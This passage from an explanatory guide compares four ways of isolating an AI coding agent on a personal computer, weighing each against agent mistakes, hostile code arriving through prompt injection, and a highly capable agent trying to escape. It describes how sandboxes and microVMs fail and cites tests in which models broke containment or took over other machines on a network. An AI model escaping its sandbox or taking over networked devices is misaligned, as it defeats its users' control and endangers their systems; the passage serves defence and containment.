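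The NCSC's finding covers only the attacks the agency knows about. Current tools are easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that later ones may not be. Its evidence also comes from organisations, which mostly try to keep attackers' code out, whereas an agent's user lets unfamiliar code in every day. The finding still supports taking basic precautions on a personal computer, because the poisoned packages that have hit developers also relied on simple weaknesses, such as readable keys and an open network.

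The gap between the two findings may soon narrow. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The agency also considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. In September 2026, attacks had not yet risen in step with the record number of software fixes, but by late November the NCSC was reporting the marked rise. An estimate for a personal computer therefore needs review every few months and whenever the user changes the agent's permissions.

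### Four setups against three threats

The table compares four setups by how well they protect the user's main computer and files. In the three protected setups, the agent can contact only approved addresses. The microVM and the separate computer hold a copy of the project but no valuable keys. The separate computer is also on its own network.

| Setup | A mistake | Ordinary hostile code | A highly capable agent trying to get out |
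|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Operating-system sandbox | Enough for files outside the project | Usually enough if it also hides credentials | Not enough |
| Updated microVM | Enough | Enough, if the user reviews the returned work | Slows the agent, but not enough alone |
| Separate computer | Enough | Enough, if the user reviews the returned work | The best of the four, without a guarantee |

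An operating-system sandbox is enough protection against most mistakes because a confused model rarely tries to exploit a kernel flaw. If the model tries to delete a folder outside the project, the kernel blocks it. This protection follows from how the sandbox works, so estimating it doesn't require attack statistics, but the user should check that the sandbox is on. The agent can still damage the project itself, which the user can restore from a backup that the agent can't change.

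Ordinary hostile code, such as the jscrambler and LiteLLM malware, takes what the user's account can already read and sends it out. NVIDIA treats three limits as mandatory against attacks that begin with a prompt injection: blocking unapproved network connections, file writes outside the project, and all changes to the agent's configuration files. Its red team says together they block the simple techniques it has seen. An operating-system sandbox can enforce all three. But with Claude Code's and Codex's default read access, one overly broad network rule could expose every key on the machine.

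Mistakes do less harm in a microVM because the user's home folder isn't inside it. NVIDIA recommends virtualisation but doesn't require it, and notes that the slowdown is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model. According to Marchand and colleagues, the NCSC regards a hypervisor as the minimum for strong isolation, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. A microVM is the better choice for someone whose agent regularly installs unfamiliar packages.

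If the user puts keys inside a sandbox, it can't protect them from the code running there. Cohen and Fogel (2026) compared 14 sandboxes in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* and found a way for every type to fail. They argue that a microVM containing cloud credentials is hardly safer than a container with the same credentials. Their employer, Pillar Security, sells protection for agents, but the point follows from what a sandbox does, which is to protect the host from the code inside.

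There is little evidence that a microVM can contain a highly capable agent. In the Trail of Bits test, the microVM Firecracker held where an ordinary virtual machine had failed. That is a reason to prefer a small attack surface, but one result is far too little to estimate a failure rate.

Running the agent on a separate computer removes the risks of a shared kernel and hypervisor, but leaves those from the network and the work the agent returns. The network risk deserves attention because in Zero Energy, models that started on one machine with no login credentials took over others. A spare laptop on the ordinary home network could give a capable agent a similar starting point, and the routers and printers there are probably less well defended than AISI's servers. On a guest network that isolates devices from each other, the agent would also have to defeat the router to reach other devices.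 Disconnecting the laptop completely would prevent attacks over the network, but the agent would then need a model that runs on the laptop itself.
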